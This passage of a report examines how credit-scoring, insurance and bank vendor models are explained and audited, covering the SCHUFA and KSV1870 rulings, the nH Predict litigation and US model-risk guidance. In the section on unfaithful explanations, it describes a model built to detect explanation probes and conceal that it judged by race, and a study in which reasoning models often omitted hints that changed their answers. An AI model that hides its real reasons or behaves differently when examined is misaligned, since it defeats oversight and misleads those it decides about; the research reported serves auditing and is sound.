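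The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that the Austrian credit agency KSV1870 had explained a score inadequately. A man had applied online for an electricity and gas contract, and within a minute the supplier refused him based on KSV1870's score. KSV1870 pleaded secrecy and gave him a list of variables, saying that each might have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial, since no other kind of effect is conceivable. Where KSV1870 did say which way a variable worked, it told him only what any layperson would guess, such as that payment problems lower a score and owning property raises it. He could not tell from this whether his data were right. This mattered in practice, because when he complained, KSV1870 recalculated his score by hand and improved it.

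The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to explain to him, in terms an average person would understand, which of his data it had used, what statistical principles it had applied, and how each piece of data had influenced the result. KSV1870 could still appeal.

The SCHUFA case also returned to the German court that had sent it to Luxembourg. In 2018 a woman with no record of missed payments had applied for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender's scale classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the lender turned her down. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden administrative court ruled in late 2025 that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score and explain how changes in her data would alter it. SCHUFA could keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret.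 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected the same things in 2014, but it had also protected the weights of individual factors, which a ranking partly reveals.

Other rulings have limited who can use the right. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), annulled a judgment against a credit agency because the lower court had not identified any decision about the man who complained. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and the lower court thought it enough that the score might have counted against him. The higher court required a specific automated decision with a serious effect. This fits the text of the GDPR, but people who get worse terms without being told why may need the explanation to find out that a decision was made. German trial courts have generally been more willing to find that a score was decisive, as PayTechLaw's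 *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes, though at least one has dismissed a claim because it found no automated decision.

SCHUFA has meanwhile replaced its score, which drew on more than 250 possible factors, with one that adds up points for twelve published criteria. Consumers can calculate their own result. The Wiesbaden court noticed that SCHUFA had announced this change while still claiming secrecy for the old score, and could find no plausible reason for the refusal.

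Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints about sudden drops in ratings and general answers to specific questions. A man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and some felt they had to stop switching. These are striking cases picked from advice centres, so we cannot infer from them how common the problems are. Some of the complaints are also about the criteria themselves. Someone who knows exactly why their score fell can still think the reason is a bad one, and may be able to object to it only because SCHUFA published it.

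Germany has since added a section on scoring, 37a, to its data protection act, with more detailed rules on transparency and on the data that agencies may use. The section is part of a consumer credit law that takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to iff (2026), a German research institute for financial services. People still have to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

### How much an explanation gives away

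A competitor could read the same letter that explains a credit score to an applicant, so Cofone and Strandburg recommend deciding separately what each audience should receive. However, a company cannot stop customers from passing their explanations on. Whether a competitor could rebuild the model from those explanations depends mostly on how exact they are.

Suppose a lender uses this score and accepts anyone with at least 530 points:

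score = 400 + 40 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 5 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

A competitor knows the three inputs and that the score is a weighted sum, but not the starting value or the three weights. An invented applicant with zero for every input scores 400, which is the starting value. With an income of €1,000 the score becomes 440, so each €1,000 of income adds 40 points. One year at the address alone gives 405, and one missed payment alone gives 340. After these four queries the competitor has the whole model and can score anyone exactly as the lender would. A sum with 250 inputs would take 251 queries, which is still very few for a computer.

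Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that this works on commercial services. Many models return a probability instead of a points total. If the model calculates that probability by putting a weighted sum through a known curve, one can convert it back to the sum and solve for the weights. The researchers also copied decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Copying a tree built from German credit records took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Copying was still possible when a service returned only its decision, but it took many more queries.

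The lender could give applicants something less revealing than an exact score. Suppose an applicant earns €3,000 a month, has lived at the same address for four years and has missed one payment, and scores 480, which is 50 points too low to pass. The lender could offer a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome: "You would have passed with an income of €4,250." It could also compare the applicant with a typical successful one, who earns €3,500, has lived at the same address for ten years and has missed no payments. By that comparison, the missed payment lowered the score by 60 points, the shorter time at the address by 30 and the lower income by 20. The lender could list the reasons in that order and leave out the points.

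| What the applicant receives | What one answer tells a competitor | What copying the model would take |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score (480) | One equation with four unknowns | Four well-chosen answers reveal every weight |
| Exact counterfactual (an income of €4,250) | One point on the boundary between yes and no | Three well-chosen answers reveal who passes, but not the scores |
| Ranked reasons (missed payment, time at address, income) | Which factor mattered more than which | Many answers, and the result is only an estimate |

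Counterfactuals can reveal more of the formula than they appear to. If the lender adds that fourteen years at the address would also have been enough, a competitor can work out that ten more years there count as much as an extra €1,250 a month. Giving a rounded range, such as "about €4,000 to €4,500", reveals less to the competitor and is nearly as useful to the applicant.

Some explanations reveal more about a model than its score does. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) studied explanations that report how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For the lender's model, one such explanation would read 40, 5 and −60, disclosing all three weights. Such explanations also exposed small neural networks, and the number of queries needed did not grow with the number of inputs. Vendors therefore have good grounds to object to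 the Vienna expert's list, and perhaps to the Bayreuth court's demand for weights, but much weaker grounds to object to a ranking or a rounded counterfactual.

Credit agencies are also harder to copy than the lender in the example. A competitor cannot invent applicants for SCHUFA, because SCHUFA takes the inputs from its own files and explains a score only to the person scored. A competitor could still collect explanation letters from willing customers, and a few hundred with exact figures might be enough to work out the formula if it is a simple sum. But the formula would have limited use without the files, which according to PPC Land contain 943 million records on 67.9 million people. SCHUFA's decision to publish its points suggests that it does not regard the formula as its main advantage over competitors.

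### Copying part of a language model

Large language models are far too big to recover this way, but their outputs can still reveal part of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal signals into a score for every possible next word. The researchers recovered its weights only up to a mathematical transformation, and did not recover the rest of the model. They also worked out the unpublished width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal signals and estimated that copying that model's final layer would cost under $2,000.

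As with the lender's score, the leak came from precise numbers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI restricted a combination of features that had let customers work out exact scores for individual words, so ordinary users lost some grey-box access. This can make oversight harder, because the same scores help measure how confident a model is.

By 2026 vendors were complaining more about distillation, and Anthropic had accused three competitors of it. Distillation uses ordinary answers, so hiding word probabilities offers little protection against it. But it requires a great many answers, whereas a person who was refused a phone contract wants an explanation of one decision. Limiting the number of queries and checking who is making them would hinder a distiller without affecting that person.

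### Explanations that do not match the model

Explanations can also reveal too little. When a model is complicated, the vendor may use a separate method to explain a score after the model has produced it (a post-hoc explanation). Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, vary an applicant's record, run the variations through the model and estimate from the results which inputs mattered. The resulting explanation simplifies the model's behaviour and can be wrong about why a particular applicant got their score.

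A vendor could deliberately make a model's explanation wrong. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that judged real defendants in the COMPAS data purely by race. It detected the made-up records that explanation methods rely on and judged those by an irrelevant feature. The methods then tended to report the irrelevant feature as the important one, although race had decided every real case.

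Explanations can also fail to match decisions without anyone intending it. A language model can write out its own reasons, which removes the need for a separate explanation method, but those reasons may still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and exam hints differ from the information in a credit file. Still, if a lender's model omitted the deciding factor that often, most refused applicants would contest the wrong thing.

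The CJEU's words "actually applied" rule out such explanations in principle, but applicants can rarely spot them. CK could, because the company had described her credit as very good and the phone operator had refused her anyway. A short points score largely avoids the problem because the explanation can be the calculation itself, as with the open alternatives to COMPAS. For anything more complicated, an authority that has received the model under the CJEU's procedure could test a counterfactual by changing the applicant's income to the stated figure and running the model again. A ranking of factors is harder to test because the order depends on whom the vendor compares the applicant with. If the lender above had used a typical applicant with five years at the address, time at the address would have dropped from second place to last, even though the model and the applicant's record were the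 same.

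## nH Predict: a court decides which documents an insurer must hand over

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the branch of America's public health insurance for older people in which a private plan provides the benefits. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. In November 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth let the program decide when to stop paying for their care. In that case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a federal court has ruled item by item on which records about a proprietary model the other side may see.

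The program compares each new patient with about six million earlier ones, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the industry. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program's reports as estimating the length of the stay, the intensity of therapy, the patient's likely improvement, the risk of a return to hospital and the support the patient will need afterwards, and as showing where similar patients went next.

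Medicare's rule for covering such a stay instead requires that the patient need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. A patient whose fracture heals slowly may still meet that test when most similar patients have gone home.

### What the two sides say

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, Potter reports, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, rather than a physician, ended coverage for him and many others. Cofone recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the program's estimates, or about five hours on a 20-day stay.

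UnitedHealth Group rejects the plaintiffs' account, most recently in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The company says that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but may not deny it. Only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can deny care, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program.

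The program could still influence denials without making any of them. UnitedHealth says care coordinators use the estimates to help schedule checks on whether a patient still qualifies, and refer doubtful cases to a medical director. If the estimate is 20 days, the coordinator may look hardest at the case around day 20. If managers also expect the stay to end about then, the medical director may feel some pressure to agree. Whether this happened depends on naviHealth's instructions, targets and habits, and the program's source code would reveal very little about those.

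The legal claims have also narrowed. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of them because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with its members and its duty to carry out that contract in good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether physicians decided independently or a program decided instead, regardless of how accurate the program was. The accuracy of nH Predict is therefore no longer the main issue, although many people know the lawsuit for the program's supposed error rate.

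### The order of 9 March 2026

In discovery, a party can demand material only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and the burden of producing it is in proportion to the case. UnitedHealth objected to many of the plaintiffs' requests on both grounds. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on seven groups of requests in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) and gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. ("Post-acute" care is care after a hospital stay.)

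| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training for claims in skilled nursing facilities, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on types of facility where naviHealth does not use the program, and on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Development | How nH Predict works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who they were | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
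| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses in general |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | The same records for all naviHealth employees |
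| Oversight | Records of the AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, and the names of its members | Nothing |
| Staff | Contact details of those who decided to end coverage for 300 patients, and names of those who trained staff to use nH Predict | Details of everyone who made such decisions, a group that runs into the thousands |

UnitedHealth had also wanted to withhold everything from before July 2019, when it began using the program. Elkins ordered it to produce policies from January 2017 and staff records from November 2017, because a change in how the company trained, paid or disciplined its staff could be circumstantial evidence for the plaintiffs. She cited an October 2024 US Senate subcommittee report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate,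 but it is weaker evidence against the program itself, because UnitedHealth hired naviHealth and adopted nH Predict at the same time, and stricter reviewers could have raised the rate without any software. Records from before and after July 2019 could help show whether the reviewers or the program caused the increase.

UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines because Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. She did not rule that they were trade secrets. She only had to decide what would help to prove a broken promise, and the staff's targets and the designers' goals are better evidence of that than the code. The justices in *Loomis*, by contrast, had to decide whether a judge could use a score whose formula the vendor kept secret.

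It is harder to decide whether the insurer must hand over the medical guidelines. If the designers had built coverage criteria into nH Predict, that would suggest they meant it to do more than help with discharge planning.

Another lawsuit could produce a different result. If stroke patients claimed that nH Predict systematically underestimated their needs, they would have a strong argument that the data were relevant. UnitedHealth might then object that the data were trade secrets, but that would not necessarily prevent disclosure. As Cofone and Strandburg explain, American courts often handle trade secrets with a protective order, which can limit access to the other side's lawyers and experts.

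Cofone praises the Minnesota order for matching disclosure to what oversight needs. The order shows that a court can make a company disclose much about its conduct without publishing its code. But Elkins matched the disclosure to a contract claim, and the documents went to the plaintiffs. The order gave the public no figures on how often UnitedHealth's denials were wrong.

### The case since March

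The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone in their position. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and allows fact-finding to continue until March 2027. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began. Many of the patients are very old, and in July 2026 their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) so that the executors of William Hull's estate could take his place.

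The two sides are now also disputing damages. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the harm is how much members overpaid for a plan worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. To calculate this, the plaintiffs want the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare, including its figures on post-acute care. In August 2026 UnitedHealth sought permission to argue that the claim is barred by the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that UnitedHealth had known about their theory for years and had raised the argument too late.

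In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth also maintained in its defence that Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong party, and that they had not completed the mandatory appeals before going to court. Humana, another large insurer that naviHealth served, faces a similar class action, according to Potter.

### What the appeal figures leave open

The plaintiffs allege that about nine in ten appeals against these denials succeed, but that patients appeal fewer than one denial in 500. People have turned the first figure into a claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That would be correct only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

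Suppose UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, patients appealed 200 of them, and 180 appeals succeeded. If appeals succeeded exactly when the denial was wrong, we know that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were correct, but we don't know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. The total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980, which is an error rate between 0.18% and 99.98%.

It is hard to guess where in that range the truth lies. Patients who have recovered have no reason to appeal, so the denials that people do challenge may be unusually bad ones. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill or confused to appeal, or may have no relatives to do it for them. An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received new medical records, so the original decision may have been reasonable. Cofone may well be right that the system was producing errors at scale,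 but the two figures behind that conclusion do not establish it.

Compared with other insurers, the low number of appeals seems to be the more unusual figure. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The comparison is rough because these requests usually concern care that has not started. Even with that many appeals, the same calculation would give a range from about 10% to 98%.

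A random sample would narrow the range far more. UnitedHealth, or a regulator, could list all 100,000 denials, draw 400 at random, and give independent physicians each patient's records as they stood on the day of the decision. The physicians would apply Medicare's rule without seeing the program's estimate or the result of any appeal. If they found 120 of the 400 denials wrong, the estimated error rate would be 30%, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points. A sample of 1,600 would halve that margin.

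If two physicians each spent an hour on every file, reviewing the 400 files would take 800 physician-hours, and nobody would need to see the model. The physicians could also review a sample of approvals to find out how often UnitedHealth paid for care that patients did not need. Together, the two samples would give error rates for both denials and approvals.

The sample would measure UnitedHealth's decisions, and nH Predict may not have caused all the mistakes in them. Comparing the program's estimates with actual stays would not settle that either, because the estimates would look accurate if staff had followed them when ending stays. A better test would use patients whose records show that they still needed daily skilled care after the estimated date. If physicians decide independently, these patients should keep their coverage about as often as similar patients with longer estimates. An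 examiner could check this from the program's reports and the patients' files, again without the source code.

### The public as principal

Cofone and Strandburg explain why an organisation might prefer not to publish such figures. They start from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal depends on an agent who knows more about the work and has interests of their own. For example, a homeowner cannot see from the ground whether a roofer has used good materials, so the roofer may be tempted to use cheap ones. Cofone and Strandburg treat the companies that build and use decision-making systems as agents of the public. They base this on laws that limit how private companies may treat people who want a job, a home or a loan, though they acknowledge that how far these duties should extend is disputed. The description fits a Medicare Advantage insurer quite well, because the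 insurer administers a public benefit.

An agent's interests can affect a system's design. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they should, so they choose a substitute, such as how long similar patients stayed. They may pick one that is cheap or convenient for the company, while its mistakes harm other people. Cofone and Strandburg cite false positive figures above 99% for PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. A police department that buys it will complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms, and the people affected by false alarms have no say.

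An insurer's incentives are similarly unbalanced. A wrongful approval costs it money, but it hears about a wrongful denial only if somebody appeals. In the example above, it would have to pay for care in 180 cases out of 100,000 whether a tenth or nine-tenths of its denials were wrong. UnitedHealth would therefore see little sign in its own accounts if it were using nH Predict to deny care that patients needed, though this does not prove that it designed or used the tool to do so.

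The same interests affect what an organisation discloses, because it faces the harms of disclosure, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefits go to others. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want the law, not the organisation, to decide what it must reveal.

They propose to do this in stages. Every organisation that uses a system for important decisions would first publish the system's error profile and the distribution of outcomes across groups. If both kinds of mistake were rare in every group, accountability would require little further scrutiny. If both were common, the organisation would have to justify using the system at all. Between these extremes, it would have to explain any large imbalance. Some imbalances are reasonable. Refusing food stamps to a hungry family almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that could manage without, so a good system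 might make more wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals. An insurer whose mistakes were mostly wrongful denials would find the imbalance harder to defend.

If the explanation was poor, the organisation would have to disclose more, such as the sources of its data, its testing methods, or code with the sensitive parts removed. The most sensitive material might go only to an auditor, a regulator or a court. Cofone thinks that UnitedHealth's denial rates would have caused alarm years earlier if the company had been required to publish them.

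### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Organisations that resist disclosure often say that people would game the system. For Cofone and Strandburg, this is a serious danger only if four conditions hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect substitute for what it should measure.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

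The credit applicant who pays off a card balance for one day meets all four. A patient in a nursing facility usually cannot change the age or fracture that an estimate depends on. The facility might have more opportunity, because it writes many of the records, and more incentive, because a longer stay may bring it more money. That could justify keeping some of nH Predict's rules from facilities, but not withholding a denial rate or an error profile.

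Cofone and Strandburg add that an accurate system is usually hard to game. An employer that wants people committed to community service could look for five years of regular volunteering, which few people would fake to get a job. Ten hours would be easy to fake, but also a poor test of commitment. They accept that secrecy is sometimes the best available option, when a moderately accurate system can be gamed and a better one would be too expensive.

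Their test for trade secrets is whether disclosing a particular item would let competitors exploit a company's investment for free and stop the company from recovering it. If a public agency paid for a custom-built system, the contract has already covered the development cost. If the company collected its data as a by-product of other business, it may have invested less than it claims. A company with patents or a head start over its rivals has less need of secrecy.

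naviHealth has a reasonable claim under this test, at least for its code and data. It serves other insurers besides UnitedHealth, and a competitor with its rules and its records of millions of patients could offer a similar service much more cheaply. Denial rates would give a competitor no such help.

### Problems with publishing error rates

Measuring an error rate requires agreement on which decisions were right, and physicians can disagree about whether a patient needed daily skilled care or another setting would have been good enough. Suppose two physicians review the 400 files and both call the denial wrong in 80 cases and right in 240, but disagree about the other 80. The error rate is then anywhere from 20% to 40%, and a larger sample would not reduce that uncertainty. Cofone and Strandburg reply that outcome distributions do not depend on such judgements, and that an organisation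 that cannot estimate its error rate should not use the system for important decisions. This is a fair demand of an insurer, which has the files and can publish how often its reviewers disagreed. It is harsher on an employer, who never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have worked.

Outcome figures can mislead too. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of claims from patients with complicated conditions and 20% from patients with simple ones. If 80 of every 100 claims are for complicated conditions, it denies 8. If the mix later reverses, so that 80 are for simple conditions, it denies 17. The overall rate has more than doubled, although the insurer treats each kind of patient exactly as before. Totals can also hide a change for the worse. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this by letting the organisation rebut the suspicion. This insurer could do so with a breakdown by condition, but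 journalists and patients may already have drawn conclusions from the overall rate.

Honest vendors would also have to pay for the tests, because nobody can identify the dishonest ones in advance and apply the rule only to them. Cofone and Strandburg say that developers already hold much of the necessary data, and would require developers to use sound methods and publish them. For UnitedHealth, which earned about $32 billion from operations in 2023, 800 hours of physicians' time is a trivial expense. It is also small compared with the litigation, in which the company had produced nearly 55,000 pages before Elkins ordered it to produce more. For a small company with one product, the same review could be a real burden, and a careful reviewer might make its product look worse than a competitor's product that was reviewed more leniently. A regulator could reduce both problems by drawing the samples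 and paying the physicians itself.

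## Bank guidance on vendor models: monitoring a model one cannot open

UnitedHealth could examine nH Predict because it owns the company that makes it, but a bank that licenses a credit model usually can't look inside it. The bank still has to know whether the model works, and in April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on how to find out. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

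### What supervisors wanted in 2011

Banks lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis on mortgage securities that models had rated as safe. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives a broader reason for its advice. Banks were using models for more complex products and more kinds of decision, from approving loans to working out how much capital to hold. The 2011 guidance replaced OCC guidance from 2000, which had concentrated on validation. It also covered how banks develop, use and govern models, and drew on what OCC (2011) called the accumulated lessons of the past decade.

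Supervisors use "model risk" to mean the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A model can contain mistakes, or a sound model can be misused, as when a bank applies a score built on data from salaried city workers to farmers. The main defence is "effective challenge", which means that people who understand the model but did not build it, and who have enough standing to get it changed, should look for its faults.

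Validating a model is difficult when another company built it. *Validating Vendor Models*, by RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models for banks, lists the usual obstacles. The bank cannot interview the developer or read the code, the documentation is poor, the evidence and data from development are missing, and nobody can see what the custom settings do. Vendors do supply user guides, but these explain how to operate a model and are of little help in judging whether it is sound.

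SR 11-7 applied the same principles to bought models as to a bank's own. Banks were to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had built and tested the product and to state clearly where it might fail. Banks were also to find out what data the vendor had used and whether the data were representative of their own customers. Where banks could not see the code, they could rely more on tests that did not require it. Small banks did not necessarily need their own model developers, but they still had to choose a suitable model.

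### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew this advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) introduced the replacement text to its examiners, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

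The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is much shorter, and its section on vendors has only two paragraphs. It acknowledges that a bank might not receive a proprietary model's code, data or methodology, but keeps the principle that the bank should validate the model anyway.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the vendor | Banks should require evidence of development, test results and known limitations | Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance |
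| Substitutes for reading the code | More sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The vendor section names neither |
| Checks during use | The bank analyses its own outcomes, and the vendor monitors performance and tells its clients | The bank monitors the model and analyses outcomes |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |

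The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complicated models or does unusual business. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

Even for the largest banks, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under an exception in a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that never checks its vendor's credit model could therefore face supervisory action, but its supervisor would have to show more than a departure from the guidance.

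Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the applicant's letters. The agencies left banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised this gap. It is awkward because banks have had far less practice at validating these systems than the models that remain in scope.

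OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". None seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a May speech that banks were using their existing risk frameworks for AI and that regulators should assess whether their guidance was fit for the future.

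Bank examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

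The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for artificial intelligence, adopted from a recent executive order, so the framework covers ordinary AI products. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need closer supervision than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that banks may adapt their testing to models that a third party supplies or continuously updates, and that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

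### Checking a model by its results

The most direct test is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 5% of a group of 1,000 borrowers at a bank will default. If the prediction is right, the bank should expect about 50 defaults, and the number will usually fall between 37 and 63. If 80 borrowers default, the prediction is probably wrong for this bank's customers. But the range of 37 to 63 assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, so 80 may default even if the model was reasonable when the bank bought it.

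The results also arrive late. A bank that makes five-year loans cannot wait five years to learn whether its model works, so SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures, which might include the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. A harder problem is that the bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To learn more, it could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and accept some losses.

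Loan officers provide further evidence when they overrule the model. If the loans they approve against its advice perform as well as the rest, the model may be too strict. The Federal Reserve and the OCC regarded frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that a model may need rebuilding.

A bank can also build its own simpler model as a benchmark, perhaps using income, existing debt and missed payments, and study the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose the vendor's model approved 300 borrowers whom the benchmark would have refused, and 45 of them (15%) defaulted. If only 5% of the other approved borrowers defaulted, the benchmark captures a risk that the vendor's model misses. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have been trained on the same faulty records. If the benchmark predicts just as well overall,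 the bank may have no reason to keep paying for the vendor's model, and the same may be true of some courts that pay for COMPAS.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't require outcome data, so a bank can do it before signing a contract. The bank changes one input slightly and checks how the score changes. If an applicant's income rises from $50,000 to $50,500 and the score falls by 60 points, something is probably wrong. Changing several inputs together can expose odd interactions, and extreme values can show where the model stops making sense. But the test doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that gave everybody the same score would be perfectly stable. The vendor may also limit test queries to keep customers from copying the model.

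A bank can do only as much of this as its contract with the vendor allows. The contract could allow a fixed number of test queries and forbid the bank to use them to build a competing product. It could also require the vendor to share its own monitoring results and announce changes in advance. A particularly useful term would require the vendor to keep the old version running beside the new one for some months, so that the bank could compare both sets of predictions with the same outcomes. SR 11-7 recommended this method for any adjusted model.

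### What the population stability index detects

While a bank waits for outcomes, it can check whether its applicants still resemble those on whom it tested the model. Lenders commonly use the population stability index for this. They divide the scores into bands, take the share of applicants expected in each band from an earlier period, and compare it with the actual share:

index = sum over the bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

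Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each band adds a positive amount whether its share has grown or shrunk, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out. Suppose the bank used to have a quarter of its applicants in each of four bands and now has many more with low scores.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
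| Second | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | | | | | 0.228 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 is unimportant and one above 0.25 requires action, so 0.23 is a reason to investigate. But the rule's thresholds don't depend on the number of applicants, and with only 50 in the new period, the index would exceed 0.15 by chance alone about one time in twenty.

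The formula contains no outcomes, so it cannot measure accuracy. Suppose 20% of borrowers in the lowest band default, then 10%, 5% and 1% in the bands above, exactly as the vendor predicted. If the bank accepted everyone, the change in the mix of applicants would raise its overall default rate from 9% to about 12%, even though the model's predictions for each band were still accurate. Conversely, if a large local employer closes, defaults may double in every band before anyone's score changes, and the index would stay at zero while the model's predictions became badly wrong.

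The index also cannot show whether scores moved because the applicants changed or because the model did. A bank can check by resubmitting a fixed set of old applications every month. If a conventional credit model scores the same applications differently, the vendor has changed something.

### Language models that change without notice

A bank might rent a language model that runs on the vendor's computers, sending it text to sort customer complaints or read income figures from payslips. The vendor can replace the model, add a filter or compress the weights to save money, and the bank may see only that the answers change. Some vendors sell dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but eventually retire them. Resubmitting old cases to detect changes is also less conclusive with a language model, because it can answer the same question differently on two runs even when the model has not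 changed.

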